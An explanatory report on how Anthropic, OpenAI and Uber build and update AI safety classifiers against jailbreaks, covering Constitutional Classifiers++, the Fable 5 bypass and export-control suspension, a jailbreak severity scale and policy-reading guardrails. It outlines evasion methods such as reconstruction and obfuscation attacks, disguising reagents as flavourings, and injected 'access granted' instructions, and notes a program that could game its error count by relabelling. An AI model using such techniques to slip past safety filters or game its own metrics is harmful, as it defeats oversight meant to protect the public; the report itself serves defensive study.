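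By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak in the roughly nine months since the launch, so the defences had done better than it had estimated. But jailbreaks that testers reported privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. It did not say how many days the fixes took, and its description of rapid response no longer included the 1-to-10-day figure. On this evidence, the estimate held because jailbreaks were rare, and the speed of the fixes went largely untested in public.

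The estimate also allows for failures unrelated to jailbreaks. Anthropic treats any period when the answer classifiers are down and harmful answers get through as similar to one with a public universal jailbreak, but worse. It expected such periods to be rare. During Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

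A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Retraining the classifiers could not have closed the gap, because this traffic never passed through them. The gap didn't let the general public bypass the classifiers, but it lasted eleven months, far longer than either tier of response should take.

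### Constitutional Classifiers++: a redesign

The two-classifier system had a weakness that the rapid tier couldn't fix. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past both classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters fragments of a harmful question through harmless text, such as a block of computer code, and asks the model to reassemble the question and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, as in the riddle about "winter's breath". Some testers had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings.

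More training examples would not have helped much against the disguised answers. A classifier that reads only the answer gets the same text whether the user is baking a cake or using a code agreed a moment earlier, so training on both cases would attach opposite labels to identical texts. The classifier also needed to read the request, which required a change to its architecture.

These attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a hard set of science questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Cunningham and colleagues worried that attackers could find versions that reduced the model's capability less.

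The work fits Anthropic's definition of the long-term tier, a new architecture in response to a fundamental vulnerability, though the paper never describes it that way. The redesign went through several stages before the paper appeared in January 2026, a year after Sharma and colleagues' paper.

The first redesign was the exchange classifier, which needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues let their existing request classifier continue into the answer. The work lay in finding the flaw, testing the new arrangement against human attackers and providing the extra computing. The exchange classifier also took longer to break: one tester found a universal jailbreak after 100 hours, while testers had found four against the old pair in an average of 27 hours. The cascade came next and cut computing by a factor of 5.4. An updated main classifier and better software accounted for a factor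 of 3, so the screening itself contributed a factor of about 1.8.

For the final version, the team replaced the screening classifier with a probe. While a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the text looks. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

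Two choices in training made the probe good enough to use. The team averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word couldn't trigger it. They also weighted the training errors:

weight of token t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ), summed over all tokens k

Here z_t is the averaged score at token t, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Two answers may share a harmless opening paragraph, with only one becoming dangerous later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score for that paragraph, since half the answers that start this way are labelled "harmful". With the weighting, tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless and raise its score when the dangerous part begins.

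The team tested the probe on about 7,000 red-team exchanges written by people whose attacks were not in the training data. The probe outperformed the small screening classifier and nearly matched the main one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason to use it for screening rather than final decisions.

In the finished system the probe follows every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. That classifier doesn't decide alone. The system combines the two scores:

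final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A high probe score can get an answer blocked even when the classifier gives it a low score, whereas in an ordinary cascade a mistake by the second filter overrides the first filter's result. Combining the two works well because their errors are fairly independent.

The team ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which the system judges live conversations without affecting them. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the three earlier versions:

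| System | Computing (original pair = 100) | Serious breaches found by testers | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade. Anthropic puts the extra computing needed to run it on Claude Opus 4 traffic at about 1%, down from 23.7% for the 2025 design.

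Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's headline figure of 87%. The company compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 for a classifier with a different constitution, on chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their own comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic. The drop from that baseline is about a third, and the exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less traffic than the final system does.

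The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found one serious breach, meaning an attack that, on more than five of eight questions, drew at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None found a universal jailbreak. But if the system were only as robust as the cascade before it, and breaches occurred at a steady rate per attempt, 198,000 attempts would produce one breach or none about 48% of the time. If it were only as robust as the original pair, the chance would be about 12%. The team also changed the questions and rewards between rounds of testing, so the rounds are harder to compare. Bounty testers can also miss attacks. They found no universal jailbreak against the cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

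The redesign may also have made later updates easier. The first filter in a cascade most needs quick updates, and a probe suits that role. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes take very little compute to train and reached full performance on about a quarter of the training data. The researchers could also train several versions at once. But a probe works only with the model whose activations it learned from, so each new version of Claude needs a new one.

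### The arrangement in late 2026

When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the service now passes it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, rather than refusing it. A false positive is therefore less of a problem for the user, and Anthropic was willing to launch Fable 5 with a classifier that flagged almost every biology question and to narrow the classifier later.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the narrowing took several weeks. Staff rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use requests. If training took about as long as in 2025, 30 to 40 minutes, nearly all of those weeks went on deciding what to allow and making sure the classifier followed the decision.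 Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

Anthropic has made more progress on finding weaknesses quickly. In October 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that the company had compared an automated red-teaming system with its bug bounties between April and September, on three generations of production biology classifiers. Across eight questions and three classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

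Three generations in under five months also suggest that Anthropic now substantially revises these classifiers every month or two, which is slower than retraining in hours but faster than redesigning over many months. Anthropic can use the automated system to look for weaknesses in each new version before release.

The same result shows that all three generations had weaknesses that software could find within two days. Anthropic made the comparison question by question, so it doesn't establish that the software found universal jailbreaks. But the 2025 estimate was based on a skilled person needing dozens of hours to find one, and an attacker who can automate the search as Anthropic has would need far less of a skilled person's time.

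## Claude Fable 5: a new classifier within weeks and a recalibration over the summer

Claude Fable 5 was the first big public test of Anthropic's response process. On June 9, 2026, the company released one new model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted organisations that use it for defensive cybersecurity under Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with much stricter classifiers. On June 12, the US government put export controls on both versions after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic took them offline for all users. Fable 5 became available again on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier.

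### The safety margin

Anthropic considers the model behind both versions better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls this over-blocking a safety margin and says the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

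Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and a plain request to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, scores 0.9. If the service blocks everything above 0.5, a jailbreak has to lower the score by 0.4 to get through. Blocking everything above 0.2 widens that margin to 0.7, but the service then also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

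The margin also makes weak jailbreaks less useful, because the requests that slip through first are the borderline ones, and few of those are dangerous. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block ransomware and other plainly malicious work, as well as penetration testing and exploit writing, which security professionals do legitimately but which look much like an attack. The margin extends the block to a lot of lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, and also catches some ordinary debugging and patching.

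Blocked requests fall back to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi wrote that something like 5% of ordinary queries set off the safeguards. That is about a hundred times the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged in December 2025, though their system covered a narrower subject. thezvi argued that users should compare Fable 5 with having Opus all the time, because Anthropic was never going to give everyone the unprotected model.

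That argument works for people who rarely deal with the blocked subjects, but security professionals gain much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version that followed in September, reports that the classifiers fire so consistently on cyber tests that the model performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The fallback also doesn't always work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that both versions scored zero on every task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where the safeguards intervened.

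A wide margin gives a developer time to build a better classifier, because the developer can widen the margin much faster than it can safely narrow it. Lowering a threshold takes minutes, but raising it lets harmful requests through along with harmless ones unless a better classifier can tell them apart, and building that classifier is slow. Anthropic made this tradeoff most openly in biology, where it launched Fable 5 with almost every question blocked. It said that waiting for much more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

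### The bypass and the suspension

Soon after launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made the first claim of a jailbreak, posting screenshots of Fable 5 discussing explosives, cyberattacks and other subjects. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general public information. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had gotten the model to stop refusing but had not bypassed the separate classifiers.

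A report by Amazon researchers had far larger consequences. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Commerce Department acted on June 12, after the government learned of the report. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government didn't publish the letter.

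Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. This worked immediately, but it blocked a writer in Ohio as well as an attacker abroad. At least one customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal authority.

On June 26, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and the bypass concerned Fable 5. This was probably because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5. The controls ended on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and users got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it.

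In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in a small share of the remainder, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how many more, or how well the classifier blocks variants of the technique. Peng and colleagues' retrained guard did much worse on variants than on strategies it had seen, so the 99% figure probably overstates the protection against an attacker who changes the method.

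The repair took at most 18 days, from the directive to the announcement of the fix. That is longer than the 1 to 10 days Anthropic cited in 2025 for many of its rapid responses, but much shorter than a redesign. Training probably took up a small part of that time. Anthropic also reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, tested other models on the same vulnerabilities, and had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, check its safeguards. Nobody could use the bypass while the model was offline, so the delay hurt legitimate users more than it helped attackers.

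### How serious was it?

The government treated the bypass as a national security matter. One of its two legal grounds for the controls was an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but said it was unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. When the government lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", the Miami Herald reported.

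Amazon's own assessment is less clear. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, says a US company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way to reach the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including the ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. If that company was Amazon, it took the finding far more seriously than Anthropic did. Amazon later helped review the evidence.

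Anthropic considered the bypass minor from the start. On June 12 it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Its later tests supported that view. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only the safety margin and had exposed routine defensive work.

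These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because a more determined user might have used it to get help that Haiku 4.5 can't give. Anthropic also doesn't say how much help the weaker models got, and a model finds a flaw much more easily when it is told where to look. The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't settle the question either, because it came after the new classifier was ready. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well even of the old safeguards, which had prompted the suspension.

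### A scale for choosing how fast to respond

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Software security has one for ordinary vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

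| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many different attacks the technique works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
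| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0. Otherwise, staff can raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

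Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how to respond to each new jailbreak. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It hasn't yet set deadlines for the lower levels.

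Anthropic's earlier plan sent attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness to the slower of its two response tiers. One rule in the new scale reverses that logic, making the lack of a quick fix a reason to raise the level. The two ideas are compatible if staff quickly add a crude stopgap, such as a wider margin, and spend the following months on the proper repair.

By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score at or near zero on capability gain, so it might not count as an urgent jailbreak. The company still trained a new classifier within weeks and accepted more false positives. It moved that fast because of the government's order, which helps explain why it wants governments to use the same scale. But a shared scale alone wouldn't have ended the June dispute. Press accounts of the warning to officials imply a high capability gain and Anthropic's tests imply almost none, so the two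 sides would first have had to agree on how large the gain was.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This scoring is sensible because blocking what anyone can already do mostly hurts defenders. It also means that one company's weak safeguards lower the scores of jailbreaks on everyone's models, since once a capable model is widely available without good protection, getting the same help from a better-protected model counts as a smaller gain.

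### The biology classifier

Anthropic announced its next big change on August 7, to the biology classifier. In June it had patched the cyber classifier, which had let something through. The biology classifier was blocking too much, as Anthropic had expected when it launched Fable 5 with such a broad filter. No attacker was forcing Anthropic to move quickly. The update required a rewritten constitution, new training data and retraining, and it arrived 59 days after launch.

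Dangerous biology was hard to separate from useful biology because the two often involve the same steps. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. A classifier that judges by subject alone would block this work or allow its misuse, so the new constitution had to describe harmless uses in detail.

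In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model after the update. People can now ask about lab results and symptoms with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional research in biology.

In August Anthropic described the 85% as a fall in all biology-related fallbacks. On September 1 it made the narrower claim that after the same update the classifier fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. It also said in August that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no recall figures from before and after. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all of the improvement came from better separating harmless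 requests from harmful ones, or whether some of it came from missing more harmful requests.

### The cyber classifier after June

The cyber classifier was recalibrated later. It kept its two-stage design, modelled on Constitutional Classifiers++. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* described this design at the June launch, and Fable 5.1, released on September 1, still uses it. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful cyber conversations and on altered versions of them that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most. It then repeatedly added attacks that its automated red-teaming software found. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because it thinks they make large-scale abuse possible.

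The bigger change was to the policy, which now lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Fable 5.1 still blocks writing exploits and searching for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers rely on more often because they lack the source code. Anthropic was therefore offering every customer much the same ability less than three months after a government suspended Fable 5 over a bypass that made it find vulnerabilities. This is consistent with the reasoning behind Anthropic's severity scale, since other available models could already find many such flaws.

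Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards than on Fable 5. Some of the reduction came from the new policy, because requests Anthropic has decided to allow no longer set off the classifier. The rest came from better accuracy on defensive work such as patching known flaws and responding to incidents, where Anthropic measured far fewer blocks. The margin remained wider than for Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5.

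Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the gap between their scores roughly indicates how much the remaining safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Some of the gap may be chance, but blocked tasks probably account for most of it.

The evidence on robustness is less informative. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test, so the test can no longer show whether the next version is better or worse. As a harder test, Anthropic had an unrestricted model attack the classifiers with up to 400 messages per task. The model was told after each message whether the classifier had blocked it, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic also commissioned outside testers. It reported no evidence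 of a critical jailbreak, but critical is the top level of the scale, so serious jailbreaks could still exist below it.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. It blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, and Anthropic said that its safeguards were as strong as the previous model's. If cyber blocks fell by about the same share, then after September's 60% reduction they would be at roughly 0.40 × 0.45 = 18% of their level on Fable 5. This estimate is rough because the September figure counts interruptions per coding session and the November one counts blocked requests. Anthropic had added blocks in June in less than three weeks, but took two further releases and more than four months to remove most of them. Security teams whose work still goes to a weaker model can apply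 for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, which Anthropic had recently expanded, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

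## OpenAI's Safety Reasoner and Persona Guardrail: changing the written policy instead of the model

To let Fable 5 answer more biology questions, Anthropic had to generate new training data and retrain its classifier. A developer can skip both steps by using a classifier that reads the written policy along with each item it judges. A changed rule then applies to the next item. OpenAI built such a classifier, Safety Reasoner, for its own products, and in October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version that anyone can download and run. In October 2026 Uber described a related system, Persona Guardrail, which guards AI assistants built for a single job.

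### How a policy-reading classifier works

OpenAI gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. Suppose the forum's policy reads, "Flag posts that offer cheating software. Don't flag posts that complain about cheaters." A player writes, "Whoever sold him that program ruined my evening." The classifier gets the policy and the post together, reasons that the post mentions cheating software but doesn't offer any, and doesn't flag it. If the moderators later notice that complaints are spreading the names of cheating programs, they can add "Also flag any post that names a program" to the policy, and the classifier will flag the next complaint that names one.

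OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by giving it policies and items to label, and rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts. The rules are in the policy text, and the model has learned how to apply them. That skill is a slow-updating layer, because OpenAI would have to retrain the model to improve it.

Editing the policy probably helps most against new kinds of harm, since one added sentence can forbid them. It should help less when the policy already forbids a request but the classifier doesn't recognise it in a new disguise. A developer can describe the trick in the policy, for instance by telling the classifier to piece together questions that arrive in fragments, but this works only if the classifier is able to do that.

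Because the classifier writes out its reasoning, a developer can often see which sentence of the policy caused a wrong verdict and reword it. However, OpenAI warns in its *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard that this reasoning can contain made-up material, including rules that are not in the policy. Developers should therefore test any reworded rule on examples.

A classifier that follows written instructions may also follow an attacker's instructions, as Llama Guard 2 did in Peng and colleagues' tests. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with messages that tried to make it write "access granted" against its instructions. The larger version resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the general-purpose gpt-oss models they were built from. OpenAI doesn't know why the scores fell. It considers robustness less important here because users aren't supposed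 to talk to the model directly. The test also used the model as a chatbot rather than as a classifier. But most of what safety classifiers read comes from users, so this result is a reason to test any of them with hostile text before relying on it.

### One biology request, step by step

Suppose a ChatGPT user says that an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing and asks what to change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this kind of troubleshooting among the dual-use help that the company restricts, meaning help that has both legitimate and dangerous uses.

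A small classifier first checks only whether the conversation concerns biology. It would flag even a student's question about how flu vaccines work. OpenAI wants this filter to have high recall, so the filter forwards a lot of harmless material to a more capable model, which assesses whether it is dangerous.

Safety Reasoner then assigns ChatGPT's reply to a category in a detailed taxonomy of biological content. The categories might include textbook explanations and practical help with growing dangerous viruses. The user gets a reply that only explains in general terms why cell cultures fail, but the service can block one that diagnoses this particular experiment and proposes fixes. Researchers at organisations that OpenAI has vetted may get more help, but not the most dangerous kinds.

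The small classifier runs quickly but is slow to update, while Safety Reasoner runs slowly but is quick to update. This suits their jobs fairly well, because what counts as a text about biology changes slowly, while the kind of help that is too dangerous to give may change with every more capable model. However, harmful text outside the topics the small classifier detects never reaches Safety Reasoner.

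In some launches in 2025, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing on this reasoning. If the other 84% went on running the product, the reasoning added about 19%. That is a little less than the 23.7% that Anthropic's two-classifier design added that year, and far more than the roughly 1% that Anthropic's later system needs. The comparison is loose because the 16% is a maximum and Safety Reasoner covers more kinds of content, including self-harm, generated images and video.

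One way OpenAI limits the delay for users is by sometimes running Safety Reasoner alongside the answer. The user can start reading immediately, and the service intervenes if the verdict is "unsafe". If an answer appears at 50 words a second and the verdict takes four seconds, the user could copy 200 words before the service intervenes. This matters more when the first paragraph contains the dangerous part than when an attacker needs hundreds of answers. For images and for Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, Safety Reasoner checks the output step by step during generation and blocks unsafe results in real time.

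OpenAI can update a policy in use faster than it could retrain a classifier, but it hasn't given a figure in hours or days. Skipping training alone may save little time, because training and evaluation would take only about 1% of a ten-day response at Anthropic. More time is probably saved before training, because nobody has to collect or generate thousands of examples of the new rule.

OpenAI often launches a new model with strict rules and loosens them as it learns more about the risks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic needed a better classifier to loosen its rules safely, whereas OpenAI can try to do so by describing the harmless cases in the written policy. How well this works depends on whether Safety Reasoner can tell those cases from the harmful ones.

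### How well gpt-oss-safeguard follows a policy

OpenAI tested both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. In its internal test, each model received several policies at once and got credit for an item only if its verdict was right under every policy. The other two tests used public datasets: a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to an open-source chatbot.

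| Model | Right under every policy | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss, larger | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss, smaller | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

An item counts as correct only if the model's verdict is right under every policy, so a score around 50% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 88% of the time under each would be right under all five only about 53% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy from these scores.

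Training the models to apply policies added 14 points for the larger model and 11 or 12 for the smaller on the internal test, and between 2 and 5 points on the public sets. The smaller model did about as well as the larger one on the public sets, so a service may not need the more expensive version. OpenAI's policy for ToxicChat was a short hand-written prompt, which suggests that a developer can get a usable filter from a page or so of text.

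These tests measured how well the models apply a fixed policy. OpenAI published no test of how often a policy edit changes the intended verdicts and leaves the others alone, which a developer who plans to update a filter by editing its policy would also want to know.

A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so OpenAI suggests training one for more complex risks. But it also recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for highly nuanced subjects that small classifiers handle badly, which are often complex too. The choice probably depends largely on whether the developer has the labels. In the first weeks of a new threat, nobody has tens of thousands of examples, so a classifier that follows a written policy may be the best filter available. A trained classifier can replace it if the threat lasts.

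### The arrangement in late 2026

OpenAI still used the two-step design for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and applied it to every conversation in both biology and cybersecurity. The second step is a safety reasoner "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard".

The first step has changed since 2025. OpenAI now combines its ordinary topic classifiers with activation classifiers, which, like Anthropic's probes, read the main model's internal computations. Content that any of them flags goes to the reasoner. Combining the two kinds should raise recall more than adding another text classifier would, judging by Cunningham and colleagues' finding that a probe and a separate classifier make fairly independent errors. Updates take more work, however, because OpenAI has to train and tune the activation classifiers separately for each model.

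For its riskier uses, OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to pause an answer when the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful. The text stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check reviews the content, and the service then blocks the answer or lets it continue. This solves much of the problem of users reading an answer before it has been checked, and it delays only the conversations the classifier flags.

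OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter set of refusals that it can switch on for accounts that look risky. The training took time, but OpenAI can apply the refusals to another account without more training. The same idea could help with other slow-updating layers, as long as the developer can predict what kind of strictness it will want.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the complete set of safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The test counted the model's own refusals together with the classifiers' blocks, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the safety reasoner.

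GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and that OpenAI adjusted their refusals for high-risk requests. The separate biology classifiers remained in place. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version with those classifiers off rarely refused to help users get around biosecurity screening, while every version tested with the full production safeguards on refused.

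Developers want layers whose failures don't overlap, so OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. Here the classifiers made up for the model's failures. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. After its report, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. If that version was among those that arrived on November 6, OpenAI corrected its largest model's refusals in about a week. That is much faster than the months-long lag that Piet and colleagues described, but OpenAI had the advantage of fixing a model it hadn't yet released.

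### Persona Guardrail: a list of what the assistant is for

An Uber assistant that books rides shouldn't give medical advice or reveal internal information, even if a customer asks. *Persona Guardrail* describes how Uber's engineers wrote the policy for such assistants mainly as an allowlist, a set of short descriptions of what each assistant may do, along with a list of what to block. Each assistant has separate versions of both lists for customers' requests and for its own answers.

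To write the first draft, Uber has a coding model read the assistant's program, instructions and tools and infer what the assistant can do. Uber then runs the guardrail on real traffic without blocking anything, and adds legitimate requests that the draft missed.

An allowlist can exclude new threats without being updated. For example, an allowlist for a banking assistant would cover balances, payments and transfers, so the gambling requests that got past Sangfor's filter would fall outside it. This works only for assistants with a narrow job. Nobody could write a useful allowlist for ChatGPT, which people use for almost everything.

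The guardrail that reads these lists is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It answers with a single token, "allow" or "block", without writing out any reasoning. About 93% of its input is the same from one call to the next, mostly instructions and policy, so the system can process that part once and reuse the result. In Uber's load tests, the typical call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and nine in ten finished within about 61 milliseconds.

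Uber still gave up some protection for speed. The model it chose let through 15% of a set of general attacks, while a related model, Qwen3-VL-30B, let through 7%. But Qwen3-VL-30B took 150 milliseconds in that comparison, compared with 95 for the chosen model, and Uber wanted to stay below 100. Qwen3-VL-30B also blocked slightly more legitimate requests.

Uber also considered training a classifier on each assistant's examples. That worked well for the assistants in the training data but less well for new ones and for assistants whose jobs had changed, so the engineers would have had to keep retraining it. Uber reports this comparison only with ratings such as "medium" and "high", so it's hard to judge how large the difference was.

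### How Uber revises a list

A new function in the assistant, a new attack, a change in what customers ask for, or errors confirmed by reviewers can prompt an investigation, which may lead to a revision. None of them changes the list in use automatically.

The engineers divide their examples into a discovery pool, for working out what to change, and held-out pools, for testing the change. They put messages from related conversations, near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign in the same pool. If an attacker sent 200 versions of one trick and 100 landed in each pool, a revised list could score well on the test by blocking that one trick. Keeping the versions together lets the engineers test whether the change helps against attacks that didn't inspire it. Anthropic's split by date probably left some of the same attackers on both sides. Uber also limits how many examples it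 takes from any one source, which makes it harder for one person to shape the list by flooding the service with messages.

Most production traffic has no labels, so Uber uses a stronger model as a judge. The judge sees the message and the description of what the assistant is for, but not the guardrail's verdict, which might sway it. Reviewers then independently examine the cases where the judge and guardrail disagree, along with a sample of the cases where they agree, because two language models can make the same mistake. Uber counts a disagreement as an error only after a reviewer confirms it.

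A separate program groups the errors from the discovery pool and proposes new wording. It works on a copy of the list and can't change labels, approve its own proposal or edit the version in use. Without these limits, a program judged by the number of remaining errors could lower that number by relabelling errors.

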